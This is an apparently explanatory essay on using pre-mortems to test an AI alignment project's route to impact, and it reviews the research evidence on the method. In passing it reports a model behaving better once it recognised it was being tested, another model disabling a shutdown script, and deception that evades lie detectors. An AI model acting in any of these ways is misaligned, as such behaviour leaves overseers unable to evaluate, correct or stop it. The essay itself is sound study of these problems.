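# Pre-mortems and Advance Red-Teaming of an Alignment Research Project's Route to Impact

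## What a pre-mortem is and what a route to impact is

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people assume that a plan has already failed and write down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it for project teams, who usually run it at the start of a project, while they can still change the plan. Companies, armed forces and weather forecasters have also used it. It also suits research teams, including AI alignment teams. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. Much of it consists of experiments on existing language models, in the hope that methods that work on them will also work on more capable ones.

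Suppose four alignment researchers spend a year building a lie detector for language models. The detector is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing an answer) and flags answers that conflict with the information encoded there. The detector meets every target in the grant proposal. It catches 95% of the lies the team planted in three openly available models, a good conference accepts the paper, and within two years 140 papers cite it.

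In those two years, no AI developer runs the detector on a model before release, and no regulator asks for it. The 140 papers mention it under related work but use the methods their authors were already using. According to the proposal, the detector would lower the risk of a dishonest model reaching the public, but as far as anyone can tell, that risk has not changed.

The project is invented but plausible. Ordinary project planning would not have revealed a problem, because every milestone was technical and the team met them all.

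### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a pre-mortem as the opposite of a post-mortem, held while the project can still be improved. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic. Starting with the project manager, each person then reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, and the rounds continue until the list is complete. Afterwards the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

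Other versions add steps at the end. In the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a summary for American forecasters of Klein's 2003 book, the team addresses the two or three most worrying items immediately, schedules another meeting for the rest, and reviews the list every three or four months. McDermott (2023), who runs pre-mortems at the American research organisation MITRE, has participants spend the last two minutes writing what they could personally do to prevent the failure.

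A pre-mortem differs from an ordinary request for criticism in that the leader asks what did go wrong instead of what might. People asked what might go wrong still assume by default that the plan will succeed, so they search for flaws half-heartedly. Asking what did go wrong removes that assumption. Klein calls this prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened, and he cites a 1989 study in its support.

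People may also keep doubts to themselves for social reasons. McKinsey Quarterly describes the start of a project as its most harmonious moment, when raising a problem can look disloyal. McDermott saw this in a class Klein taught in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the day's agenda and asked for comments, and nobody spoke. He then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, and hands shot up, including McDermott's. The demonstration shows that a leader can infer little from a group's silence, but it doesn't test whether pre-mortems work, because Klein invented the method and was presenting to people who had come to learn it.

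Klein's article describes two sessions in some detail. One was for a project to give military air-campaign planners state-of-the-art algorithms. A team member who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would not easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field. It would take hours to run, and the planners needed answers quickly. The algorithm's developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team used the shortcut instead, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful.

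In the other session, about a research project at a different organisation, a senior executive suggested that the project had "failed" because the team ran out of time to prepare a business case before an upcoming corporate review of new products. No one had mentioned a time constraint during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. The project manager changed the plan to fit the company's decision calendar.

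Both stories come from the method's inventor, who presumably chose them because they went well. The corporate review is interesting for a research team because the trouble lay in the route to impact. Even if the research had gone perfectly, the project would have missed the meeting where the company decided what to do with it.

### Routes, links and adopters

A route to impact is the chain of events through which a team expects its result to change what happens in the world. Each claim in the chain that must hold for the rest to follow is a link. For the lie detector, the route might have five:

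1. The detector catches planted lies in open models.
2. It also catches lies that nobody planted, in the larger models that developers are about to release.
3. The pre-release testing team at a developer knows about the detector and can run it in the time between the end of training and the launch.
4. When the detector raises a flag, the developer delays, retrains or restricts the model.
5. That decision makes serious harm less likely, which requires, for one thing, that retraining removes the dishonesty and does not merely hide it from the detector.

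The testing team in link 3 is the adopter, meaning the person or team that must use the result for the route to work. In other routes, the adopter might be an official who writes a test into a rule, or researchers who build their next method on the result. The laptop problem in Klein's first case was a link-3 problem because the algorithm worked but its intended users had no practical way to run it.

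The invented project spent its whole year on link 1, but its route to impact depends on all five links holding. Chains of this kind are less likely to hold than they look. If a team gives each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, then by its own estimates the whole route has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Funders and research programmes usually call a written account of the route a theory of change. In the *Magenta Book*, the UK government's guidance on evaluating public programmes, a theory of change covers all the steps from inputs to final outcome, the assumptions behind them, the strength of the evidence for those assumptions, and the outside conditions that matter. The guidance also recommends working out a "negative programme theory", meaning all the reasons the steps might not happen in practice. This is very close to a pre-mortem on the route, except that it doesn't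 assume the failure has already occurred.

Research programmes have adopted the practice too. Neuromatch's *Theory of Change*, a guide for the teams in one research programme, schedules a workshop on the subject in 2026 and reviews in 2027 and 2028. In AI safety, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) includes a theory of change for pragmatic interpretability, a research agenda that applies lightweight tools for reading a model's internals to concrete safety problems. According to the entry, researchers will rapidly develop monitoring and control tools that will have an immediate and measurable impact on safety problems. A one-sentence summary has to omit detail, but this one goes from the tools to their impact without mentioning an adopter, which leaves out links 3 and 4 of the lie detector example.

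The gap between links 1 and 2 is a separate problem because alignment researchers mostly cannot test their methods on the systems they worry about. They instead use a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real goal, such as catching planted lies. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team suggests that researchers choosing a proxy task check whether success at it would actually convince them that they were nearer the real goal.

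The team's concern comes from its own work in 2024, much of which it spent on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into features that people may be able to interpret. It found designs that improved the standard measures, such as how closely the autoencoder approximates the original activations, but could not work out what reducing the error without eliminating it meant for anything the team cared about. It learned far more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where several of its hopes turned out to be wrong. The team considers it "easy to fool ourselves" in research generally.

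The same team describes a route that held for several links. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The adopter worked at the same company and already had a broken test to repair. A further link, often a harder one, is whether a better measurement changes what a company decides about a model.

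### Three ways to imagine the end of the project

Klein's instruction doesn't specify what kind of failure the team should imagine. A research project can fail in at least three ways, and imagining each one brings out different reasons for it.

A technical-failure premise is that the lie detector did not work. Perhaps it had learned to recognise the style of the planted lies and was useless on any others. A harm premise is that the detector worked, but using it made things worse. A developer might train a model until the detector stops flagging lies, and end up with one that lies in ways the detector misses. Or a clean reading might reassure managers about a model they would otherwise have held back. The no-effect premise is that the project met its technical goals but nothing outside it changed.

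The no-effect premise is the main subject here because the usual research checks are poor at catching this kind of failure. Pilot experiments and peer reviewers exist to find technical failures. If a result causes harm, someone must have used it, and that use can be traced. A result with no effect leaves nothing to trace, and the team still has a published paper that looks just like success.

Klein's usual wording tends to make people think of technical failure. In his version, the leader announces that the project "failed spectacularly", a phrase still used in *Pre-mortem* by ShadowBox Training, a company that teaches his method. In the National Weather Service summary's more extreme script, the leader looks into a crystal ball and sees a "complete, total, embarrassing disaster", so bad that the team members are no longer speaking to one another. A researcher who hears this will probably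 picture a retraction, a bug in the evaluation code, or a rival lab failing to reproduce the result. Few will picture a paper that gets 140 citations but has no impact.

This argument rests on the wording, not on experiments, and Klein's own sessions count somewhat against it. He reports that an executive at one very large company attributed the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project to interest fading after the chief executive retired. Another blamed a government agency for revising its policies and so weakening the business case. Those are failures of the route, and the dramatic wording did not stop anyone from thinking of them. But in a company, a project that nobody takes up is a visible failure, because money has been lost and a manager has to answer for it. In research, publication normally counts as success, so a team told to imagine failure may never think of a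 paper that changed nothing. The remedy is to spell the failure out. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), this is a separate step. After assuming that the plan has died, the team defines what death looks like. For the lie detector, it would mean that the paper is well received but nobody changes how they test models.

### Insiders and outsiders

The people who run a pre-mortem are the people who will do the work. They know the plan, and the exercise gives them permission to say what they already suspect. Advance red-teaming means asking people outside the project to attack its route to impact before the work starts. (In AI the word "red-teaming" more often refers to attacks on a finished model, to see whether it will misbehave. Here the target is a plan.)

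Sources disagree about whether a pre-mortem is a form of red-teaming. The National Weather Service summary says it is not, because red teams are made up of outsiders and are expensive. The Ministry of Defence lists the pre-mortem among its red-teaming techniques and allows a team to apply those techniques to its own plans, although it thinks a separate group does them best. Outsiders have no stake in the plan and may know things that nobody on the team knows, such as how a developer's testing team spends the last fortnight before a launch. However, they take time to assemble, and the planners may resent them. A pre-mortem needs only the existing team, but it cannot supply facts that no one on the team knows.

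### Why the route goes on paper first

Both exercises need a route to work on, and the team should write it down before the research begins. Nobody can attack a link that exists only in the principal investigator's head, and without a written record the team would have to rely on memory for what the original route was.

In the lie detector example, the team applies for new funding after two years. No developer has used the tool, but 140 papers have cited it. The team could easily write, without lying, that the project set out to help the research community understand how models represent truth, and that the citations show it succeeded. *Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes prediction from postdiction, which is explanation produced after the result is known, and names hindsight bias as one of the ordinary habits of mind that lead scientists to mistake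 one for the other. A team can similarly mistake a goal it adopted after seeing the results for the one it started with. If the team wrote "developers will run this before release" on a dated page at the start, anyone can compare that page with the new application and see that the goal has changed.

Scientists already do this when they preregister a study, publicly recording its hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. In *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, which is guidance for British government evaluators, Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink recommend that teams time-stamp and archive their plans before the work begins. They argue that a fixed plan also protects analysts from pressure to change their methods when the findings are unflattering. They would still let teams change a plan that no longer makes sense, provided the teams record the change and the reason.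 A research team can treat its route to impact the same way, and switching adopters halfway through may be the best decision it makes. The record can also include tripwires, which are observations chosen in advance that would oblige the team to change or stop the project.

A record does not by itself make people behave better. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. They expected fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors in the preregistered group, and found none of these. Their subject was hypotheses in psychology, so the result applies to research routes only by analogy, but it is discouraging for any team that plans to write its route down and file it. Somebody has to go back and compare the written route with what happened,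 preferably somebody who did not write the new application.

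## What experiments have found about pre-mortems

Researchers have run few experiments on pre-mortems. In *The premortem*, Collins calls the academic literature thin, and in much of it students judged a plan they would never carry out.

These experiments suggest that people who assume a plan has failed become less confident in it, and may also think of more and better reasons for the failure. The best evidence on whether pre-mortems improve outcomes comes from army cadets on a challenge course, a setting very different from a research project.

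### Where the 30% figure comes from

The 1989 study is the only one Klein cites in support of the method. According to Klein, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Other writers have since repeated the figure, but the word "correctly" is inaccurate.

Mitchell and her colleagues studied the effects of looking forward or back at an event and of treating it as certain or uncertain. According to Collins, people who imagined that an event had definitely occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. It is hard to see how they could have checked whether the reasons were correct, since an imagined event has no actual causes.

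Suppose the lie detector team can think of ten things that might go wrong. If the 1989 result carried over exactly, the same people would list thirteen after assuming that the project had failed. That figure doesn't measure how useful the extra three would be. One of them might be the reason no developer ever runs the detector, or all three might be trivial.

Later writers have stretched the claim further. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health-services paper, cites the 1989 study as evidence that prospective hindsight makes people 30% more accurate at identifying future outcomes, which would make it a forecasting method. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), the documentation for a tool that helps AI agents run the exercise, is more careful. It takes the 30% to refer to the number of reasons and rejects the idea that it means 30% better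 decisions.

If certainty produces the extra reasons, then the most important thing the leader says is that the project failed, and setting the scene two years from now may matter less. But people do seem to think differently about the past and the future. Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012), in *Prototypical prospection*, asked 56 students to imagine meeting three homeless people, either during the past year or during the next one. Students who looked ahead described people who were more like one another (4.38 against 3.64 on a seven-point scale) and more like their idea of the average homeless person. When 73 online participants described ordering pizza, the three future orders also resembled one another more than the three past ones did (6.58 against 5.43 out of nine).

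A research team asked to imagine a future failure may therefore come up with a generic one, which in research is a technical failure. Kane and colleagues did not test whether imagining that the future has already happened prevents this. Their participants could draw on real memories when they looked back, but the lie detector team has no memories of the project's second year because it hasn't happened yet.

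### Whether the extra reasons are any good

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closest to answering this in a 2016 study, whose design Collins describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. All the teams then received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

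The scenario came from a real case, so the researchers knew about some serious risks that the people involved at the time had missed. A panel of senior faculty scored the teams' work without knowing which technique each team had used. They rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each recommended change for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 on both measures.

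The pre-mortem teams identified significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting "black swan" risks, the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic ones that people had missed in the historical case. Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the pre-mortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests.

This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem yields better reasons as well as more of them. It also has an advantage over the 1989 study, because the panel could compare the teams' answers with what had actually happened. But 101 people in teams of four to six make between 17 and 25 teams, so each technique had only about ten, and all of them worked on the same torpedo.

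A pre-mortem differs from a brainstorming session in its procedure as well as its starting assumption. In Klein's procedure everyone writes alone before anyone speaks, whereas people in a brainstorming session usually call out their ideas. *Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, cites a meta-analysis which found that brainstorming groups generate fewer unique ideas than individuals do. Some of the advantage that Gallop and his colleagues measured could therefore come from the silent writing. A team could get that part of the benefit by having everyone write down what might go wrong, without assuming that the project had failed.

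Two experiments tested the assumption more fairly by comparing the pre-mortem with a worst-case exercise, which also makes people look for trouble. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced, although the kinds of reason differed. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who did the pre-mortem gave more reasons. The increase in the number of reasons, the effect people most often quote, may depend on the plan and on what the team would have done instead.

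### Confidence falls

The effect on confidence has more support. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, and summarised the results in the 2010 proceedings of a conference on crisis-management systems. One group did a pre-mortem, another critiqued the plan, a third listed pros and cons, a fourth listed only cons, and a fifth served as a baseline. Everyone rated their confidence in the plan several times during the exercise.

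People who listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or did the pre-mortem all lost more confidence than the baseline group. The drop was largest in the pre-mortem group, at about twice the size of the drop from either kind of list, according to Collins. Both the cons-only and pre-mortem groups looked for faults, but only the pre-mortem group assumed that the plan had already failed, so dwelling on the negative does not seem to account for the whole effect.

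The participants then suggested solutions, and their confidence rose again, most of all in the pre-mortem group. They may have improved the plan, but it is equally possible that people feel better once they have answered their own objections, whether or not the answers are good. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. A research team that rates its confidence only at the end of the session would miss the earlier drop.

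Klein was one of the three researchers, and Veinott has worked on several of the later studies, so much of this evidence comes from people close to the method. That is normal for a small field, but it makes independent replications more valuable.

Keysor and colleagues, including Veinott, later tested whether imagining success has the opposite effect. They showed 53 students an email from their university's IT department about a possible security breach. The email gave everyone five days to change their password or lose access to the network. Some students imagined that this plan had failed completely (the pre-mortem group), some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated filler task. Confidence, rated from 0 to 100, fell more in the pre-mortem group than in either of the others. The effect was large (d = 0.81, about four-fifths of a standard deviation).

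Only the pre-mortem group differed in confidence from the filler group. Students who imagined success were about as confident as students who imagined nothing in particular, which fits Klein's view that people assume success by default.

In Keysor and colleagues' second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or with group discussion. They found no significant difference in confidence between the two groups and concluded that working in a group had not hurt. But with about 21 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, so it gives a team no strong reason to choose between holding a meeting and having people fill in a form alone.

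### Lower confidence is not always better judgement

None of these researchers could tell whether the participants ended up well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy. Well-calibrated people are right about 80% of the time when they are 80% sure, for example. A guide to calibration from the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, cites a review of several hundred studies in which people were on average 15 percentage points too confident. If most planning teams are similarly overconfident, an exercise that lowers everyone's confidence will help more of them than it harms.

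The same guide describes a 2024 study by Kelly and Mandel, in which calibration training helped overconfident intelligence analysts but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks. A pre-mortem might also harm underconfident people, because it tends to lower everyone's confidence, whether or not it was too high. For example, the lie detector team may have already multiplied the probabilities of its five links and arrived at 33%. If a pre-mortem lowers that estimate to 15%, the team may have learned something about the route, or an hour of thinking about failure may simply have made them more pessimistic.

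The flu-plan experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins did not show that pre-mortems improve calibration, although Product on Purpose says they do and cites the experiment as the direct test. To show better calibration, the researchers would have needed to know how often such plans succeed.

### Asking for twelve reasons can backfire

The Behavioural Insights Team assumes in its advice on pre-mortems that a longer list of reasons for failure should make people less confident. In its example, a team starts out 90% sure of success, then thinks of ten plausible and serious risks. The team can no longer honestly claim to be that sure, and its confidence might drop to 70%.

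Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, found that the effect of listing reasons for success or failure depends on how hard the reasons are to think of. In their study of 227 psychology students with a real exam, some students listed three or twelve reasons they might do well, others listed three or twelve reasons they might do badly, and a control group listed nothing. The students made their lists 28 days before the exam, a few minutes before it, or just after learning their grades. Pilot testing had shown that three reasons were easy to produce and twelve were difficult. Students asked for twelve listed 9.9 on average.

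Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing rated their chance of success at 8.2 on an 11-point scale. Those who listed three reasons for failure gave 6.9, the kind of drop in confidence a pre-mortem aims for. But students who listed twelve reasons for *success* gave a rating almost as low, 7.0. Minutes before the exam, students who listed nothing were less confident than the earlier group, at 7.0, while those who had just listed twelve reasons for failure gave 8.0.

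Sanna and Schwarz attribute this to how hard the task feels. Someone who struggles to think of a ninth way to fail concludes that failure isn't very likely. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who recalled twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves less assertive than people who recalled six.

The students' study plans showed the same pattern. Sanna and Schwarz combined students' answers about when they would finish studying and how long they would spend on it into a single measure in days. Four weeks before the exam, the control group's figure was 4.4, while classmates asked just before the exam reported 0.3. Listing three reasons for failure lowered the estimate to 1.1, much closer to the reported figure, but listing twelve left it at 4.5.

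A pre-mortem differs from this experiment in ways that probably help. Klein tells people to write every reason they can think of but sets no number, so they can stop when it becomes hard. The team also pools its reasons, so six people can produce a list of twelve by contributing two each, without anyone having to strain. Sanna and Schwarz studied individuals thinking about their own exam, so we can only guess whether a long list on a whiteboard reassures a team in the same way.

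The practical lesson is not to set a quota for reasons. If a leader asks each researcher for twelve reasons why the lie detector changed nothing, some may struggle to find the last few and become more confident in the project as a result. The long list would still help the team repair the plan, since a reason can be right however hard it was to find, but it would be a poor guide to how worried the team should be.

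### Outside blame, and no more action

*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports the least encouraging results. It covers three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all, far more than any of the other experiments. In the first study, 937 people predicted NBA playoff results. In the other two, 708 people made fantasy football predictions and 615 set themselves a health goal. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams.

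Participants set a prediction or a goal, then listed at least two reasons for an imagined outcome. In the pre-mortem condition, the outcome was bad. In the comparison conditions, the outcome was good, the researchers left it open, or participants did no exercise. No single study used all three comparisons. Participants then had a chance to respond, for instance by looking up more information or changing their prediction. They also reported their confidence.

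As in the smaller experiments, the pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a good outcome. It also led people to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. People who did the pre-mortem were no more likely than others to take action that might improve the result.

Some of that blame was fair. People who predict basketball results have no influence over the games, so luck is a sensible explanation for a wrong prediction, though a less convincing one for missing a health goal. The participants also worked alone, with no colleague to challenge their explanations and no project manager who had to revise a plan afterwards. The study therefore tests the listing of reasons more than Klein's whole procedure. McDermott's extra two minutes, in which people write down what they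 could personally do, look like a sensible remedy, but these experiments did not include them.

Blaming outside causes is likely to be a bigger problem for a team using the no-effect premise than it was for the basketball fans, because when a research result goes unused, somebody outside the team has nearly always failed to use it. "The developer was too busy to run our detector" may be true, but the researchers can't change it. They could describe the same failure as a decision of their own that they can still change, such as "We never asked how much time the testing team had before a launch." If every reason on the list is an outside cause, the team will probably become less confident but carry on with the same plan.

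### Cadets on a challenge course

The strongest sign that a pre-mortem can improve results comes from a field experiment, *Premortem light* (2016), which tested a shortened version with 48 officer training corps cadets at Michigan Technological University. The cadets worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used the short pre-mortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half, so the researchers could compare each team with itself.

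With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors. They were also less likely to fixate on one approach while solving the problem. The course took no longer overall, which is useful to know because teams often skip this kind of exercise, saying they are too busy. Unlike the students with the flu plan, these cadets carried out their own plans.

A challenge course is a favourable setting for a pre-mortem, however, because the people who spot a flaw can fix it themselves and find out the same day whether the fix worked. The lie detector team has that sort of control over link 1, where the detector has to catch planted lies. It has much less over links 3 and 4, where staff at another organisation decide whether to run the detector and what to do when it raises a flag. The cadets' results are weak evidence about whether a pre-mortem would help with those two links.

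### Research teams and the no-effect premise

None of these experiments tested pre-mortems on a research project or used the no-effect premise. Participants who did a pre-mortem imagined that a plan had failed, or that a prediction or personal goal had turned out badly. Any claim that the no-effect premise works better for alignment research than Klein's usual wording is therefore an inference.

*Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, by Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, is the closest thing to a test. It describes a pre-mortem that a university research team ran on its own project, a service for people in rural communities with little or no computer experience. Users would borrow a tablet from a library and talk to a human tutor by video. The six team members included software developers and specialists in human-centred design, and the two groups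 had different worries.

They ran two pre-mortems back to back in about an hour and a half, the first on the tutoring session and the second on borrowing and returning the device. In both, they assumed the system existed and had failed catastrophically. The first produced 17 reasons for failure and 15 possible solutions, and the second produced 13 reasons and 18 solutions. Of the 33 solutions, 15 were new to everyone on the team.

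There was no comparison group, so an hour and a half of ordinary discussion might have done as well. Veinott, a co-author of the report, ran the session. The report is interesting for what the two lists contain. Most of the failures in the first were technical, such as a dropped connection, a dead battery or a tablet installing updates. The second included several that would leave a working system unused: nobody knows that the device exists, a librarian makes it sound difficult, or a user joins the waiting list and then gives up or forgets.

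The second session also led the team to notice that it had worked only with adopters (librarians and other lenders) who were already enthusiastic about the tutoring programme. It had not planned for a librarian who had never heard of the programme and did not feel confident explaining the technology, so it came up with ideas for a demonstration mode and a set of resources for lenders. An alignment team that has discussed its tool only with friendly researchers at one developer is in a similar position.

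So a team given Klein's dramatic wording can still think of failures in which the project has no effect, as the executives in his own stories did. In this case, the team found most of them when it looked specifically at the point where the device changes hands. This evidence comes from one team and a handful of items, but it suggests that asking separately about the adopter's steps may matter as much as how the leader phrases the failure.

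Bettin and colleagues also partly address the problem of outside blame. Several of their causes, including failures of the phone network and the video software, were beyond their control, so they planned to detect these failures and tell users that the fault was temporary and not theirs. An outside cause can still lead to a change in the plan if somebody asks what the team would do when it happens.

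There is even less evidence about using a language model for the exercise. Product on Purpose, which would benefit from such evidence, reports that all the studies behind its tool used human participants and that none examined a pre-mortem run by or with an AI agent. It also finds no strong evidence that pre-mortems improve final outcomes such as success rates.

### The results by outcome

| Outcome | Study and comparison | Result |
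|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | Mitchell and colleagues, as Collins reports: an event that has certainly happened against one that may happen | About 30% more reasons |
| Number of reasons | Two experiments against a worst-case exercise | No significant difference in one, more reasons in the other |
| Quality of reasons | Gallop and colleagues, as Collins reports: pre-mortem against brainstorming, with blind expert scoring | More quality risks, more effective changes to the plan |
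| Confidence | Veinott, Klein and Wiggins: pre-mortem against critique, two kinds of list and a baseline | Largest fall after the pre-mortem |
| Confidence | Keysor and colleagues: pre-mortem against imagined success and a filler task | Larger fall after the pre-mortem |
| Confidence | Sanna and Schwarz: three or twelve reasons, no pre-mortem | Three reasons for failure lowered confidence four weeks ahead; twelve raised it just before the exam |
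| Action | Gandhi and colleagues: pre-mortem against other imagined outcomes or no exercise | No difference |
| Results | *Premortem light*: cadets' short pre-mortem against their usual method | Fewer errors, no extra time overall |
| Results of a research project | No experiment | Unknown |

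## Writing down the route and running the session

An alignment team can examine the point where it passes its result to someone else, as the university team did with its library tablets, only if it has first written down who will receive the result. Writing that down takes an hour or two. The session takes about another hour and mostly follows Klein's steps, with a different premise at the start and some extra work at the end.

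### Links that can be false

A proposal for the lie detector might say that the tool will "inform the field's work on honesty". Nothing that happens in the next two years could show this to be false, because one researcher who remembers the paper at a workshop is enough to make it true. A testable link is longer:

> By June 2028, the pre-release testing team at a developer we have named runs the detector on a model before launch and uses the result to decide whether to retrain it, instead of relying only on the team's current honesty questions.

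Somebody can check whether this happened by phoning the testing team in July 2028. The sentence states who uses the result, for which decision, by when, and instead of what. If the project team can't fill in one of these details, it has already found a gap to look into.

The user should be a particular team or post, since "developers" is too broad a group to contact. Balis, Massey-Swindle and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Strategies Applied in Communities Matching Process (ISAC Match)*, describe how to get health programmes adopted in American communities. To fit a support measure, such as training, to its setting, they consider who acts, whom the action targets, when it happens and how much of it there is. Researchers can easily forget the amount, but a testing team that tries the detector once out of curiosity is a much weaker outcome than one that runs it on every model.

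The decision has to be one that could go either way. If the developer would launch the model whatever the detector showed, running the detector would not affect the decision. The date should come from the adopter's calendar, as the team in Klein's story about the corporate review found out.

"Instead of what" can be uncomfortable to fill in, because the alternative often takes little work. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, it began by reading the model's written reasoning. The reasoning showed confusion about which of two instructions took priority. Once the prompt said that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and the team stopped there without examining the model's internals.

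Similarly, in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent considerable effort, did not beat a signal researchers derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says in a footnote, "If your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." A testing team will compare the lie detector with whatever the team can do in an afternoon.

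Critics also find it easier to engage with a plan in this form. *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (Kwa, 2022) quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was unconvinced by a summary of shard theory, a research programme about how training gives a system its values. Soares wanted to know "what needs to be true about the world" for the idea to have hope. Kwa and a colleague, David Udell, then spent an hour trying to think of difficulties with a written plan, which they chose because it was concrete, not because they expected it to work.

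A team can write down a link and still not be honest about how likely it is. *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning, and cope* describes an exercise in which three alignment researchers each planned a solution to a level of the puzzle game Baba Is You. Each thought the level looked nearly impossible unless some questionable assumption held. They didn't really believe the assumption, but they rated it about 70% likely and went ahead. It was false in all three cases. Three people playing a puzzle game are weak evidence, though people who have written grant proposals may recognise this kind of estimate. For every link, the team should ask whether it would believe the claim if the plan didn't need it.

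### The DeepMind scheme and its test

The DeepMind team's scheme, published in December 2025, helps with one part of the route. A focused project starts with a theory of change, which here means a short statement of how the work could help advanced AI go well. The researchers then choose a stepping-stone goal towards that outcome, called the North Star, and finally a proxy task. They expect the theory of change to stay much the same throughout the project, but they may refine the North Star or replace the proxy task with one that tracks it better.

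The team uses the work on Sonnet 4.5 as an example. People need to be able to test how well aligned future models are (the theory of change). To do that, they must stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a test (the stepping-stone goal). Researchers therefore try to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it (the proxy task). It is hard to check that the behaviour came from recognising the test, because altering a model's internals might produce bad behaviour as a side effect, and the researchers would then have learned nothing about the original model.

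A proxy task is useful if success at it would change the researchers' minds about their progress towards the goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lie detector team thinks there is a 30% chance that its method catches real lies in the models developers are about to release. A method that can do this might have a 95% chance of catching the planted lies too, but a method that had only learned the style of the planted lies might have a 90% chance. Passing should therefore raise the team's estimate only from 30% to 31%, after a year of work.

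Now suppose that the proxy task is to catch lies a model tells without being told to, and that a genuine detector would pass with a probability of 0.7 and a style reader with a probability of 0.2. This task is harder and the team is more likely to fail it, but passing would raise the probability that the detector is genuine from 30% to 60%.

The DeepMind team uses a lie detector as an example of a bad proxy. If the detector only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", it will do very well on the benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team suggests testing on lies that arise naturally, for instance when somebody asks a model whether it faked its tests. It has doubts about this approach too, and thinks researchers could reasonably put off work on lie detection until they have better examples.

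All of this concerns the gap between links 1 and 2, from planted lies in open models to real ones in larger models. The scheme does not include an adopter. That may matter less to a team inside a company that builds and releases its own models, but researchers elsewhere need a second version of the test: would the developer's testing team do anything differently before a launch if it saw this result? Researchers can partly answer this by emailing that team.

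### Wording the premise

The leader then needs something to read out. For the lie detector, it could be this:

> It is 1 December 2028. The project met every target in the proposal. The detector catches 95% of the planted lies, other groups have reproduced the result, and the paper is well cited. Nothing else has changed. No developer has run the detector on a model before release, and none has delayed a launch or retrained a model because of it. Testing teams still use the checks they used in 2026. No official has written the detector into a rule, and no developer uses anything built on it. On your own, write down why.

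The opening paragraph rules out the failures that researchers think of most readily. The next paragraph restates the written route in the negative, so a team with a vague route will struggle to write it. For example, "The detector did not inform the field" does not describe a specific failure that people can explain.

The detail is meant to make failure easier to imagine. *Training Regime Day 4* (Xu, 2020), a lesson on a related technique, reports that intuition works better on a specific failure than a general one. Someone who plans to eat more vegetables can hardly picture failing, but can easily picture noticing at 11pm that they have not eaten any. Xu's evidence is personal experience, and no experiment has compared detailed premises with bare ones.

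Health researchers have already used a premise in which nothing happens. In *Developing a single-session strategy for the implementation of take-home naloxone*, the organisers told a group of pharmacists that "Provision of naloxone is not occurring." (Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses.) Working in groups of two or three, the pharmacists wrote their ideas on sticky notes. The organisers gave no examples at first, to avoid leading anyone's thinking, and later offered scenarios with different reasons why pharmacists might not be supplying the drug. But they also asked how to get pharmacists to stock it and talk to patients about it, so the exercise was partly a search for solutions from the start.

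The leader should also avoid giving examples when reading out the no-effect premise. If the leader mentions a busy testing team, many participants will write that on their cards.

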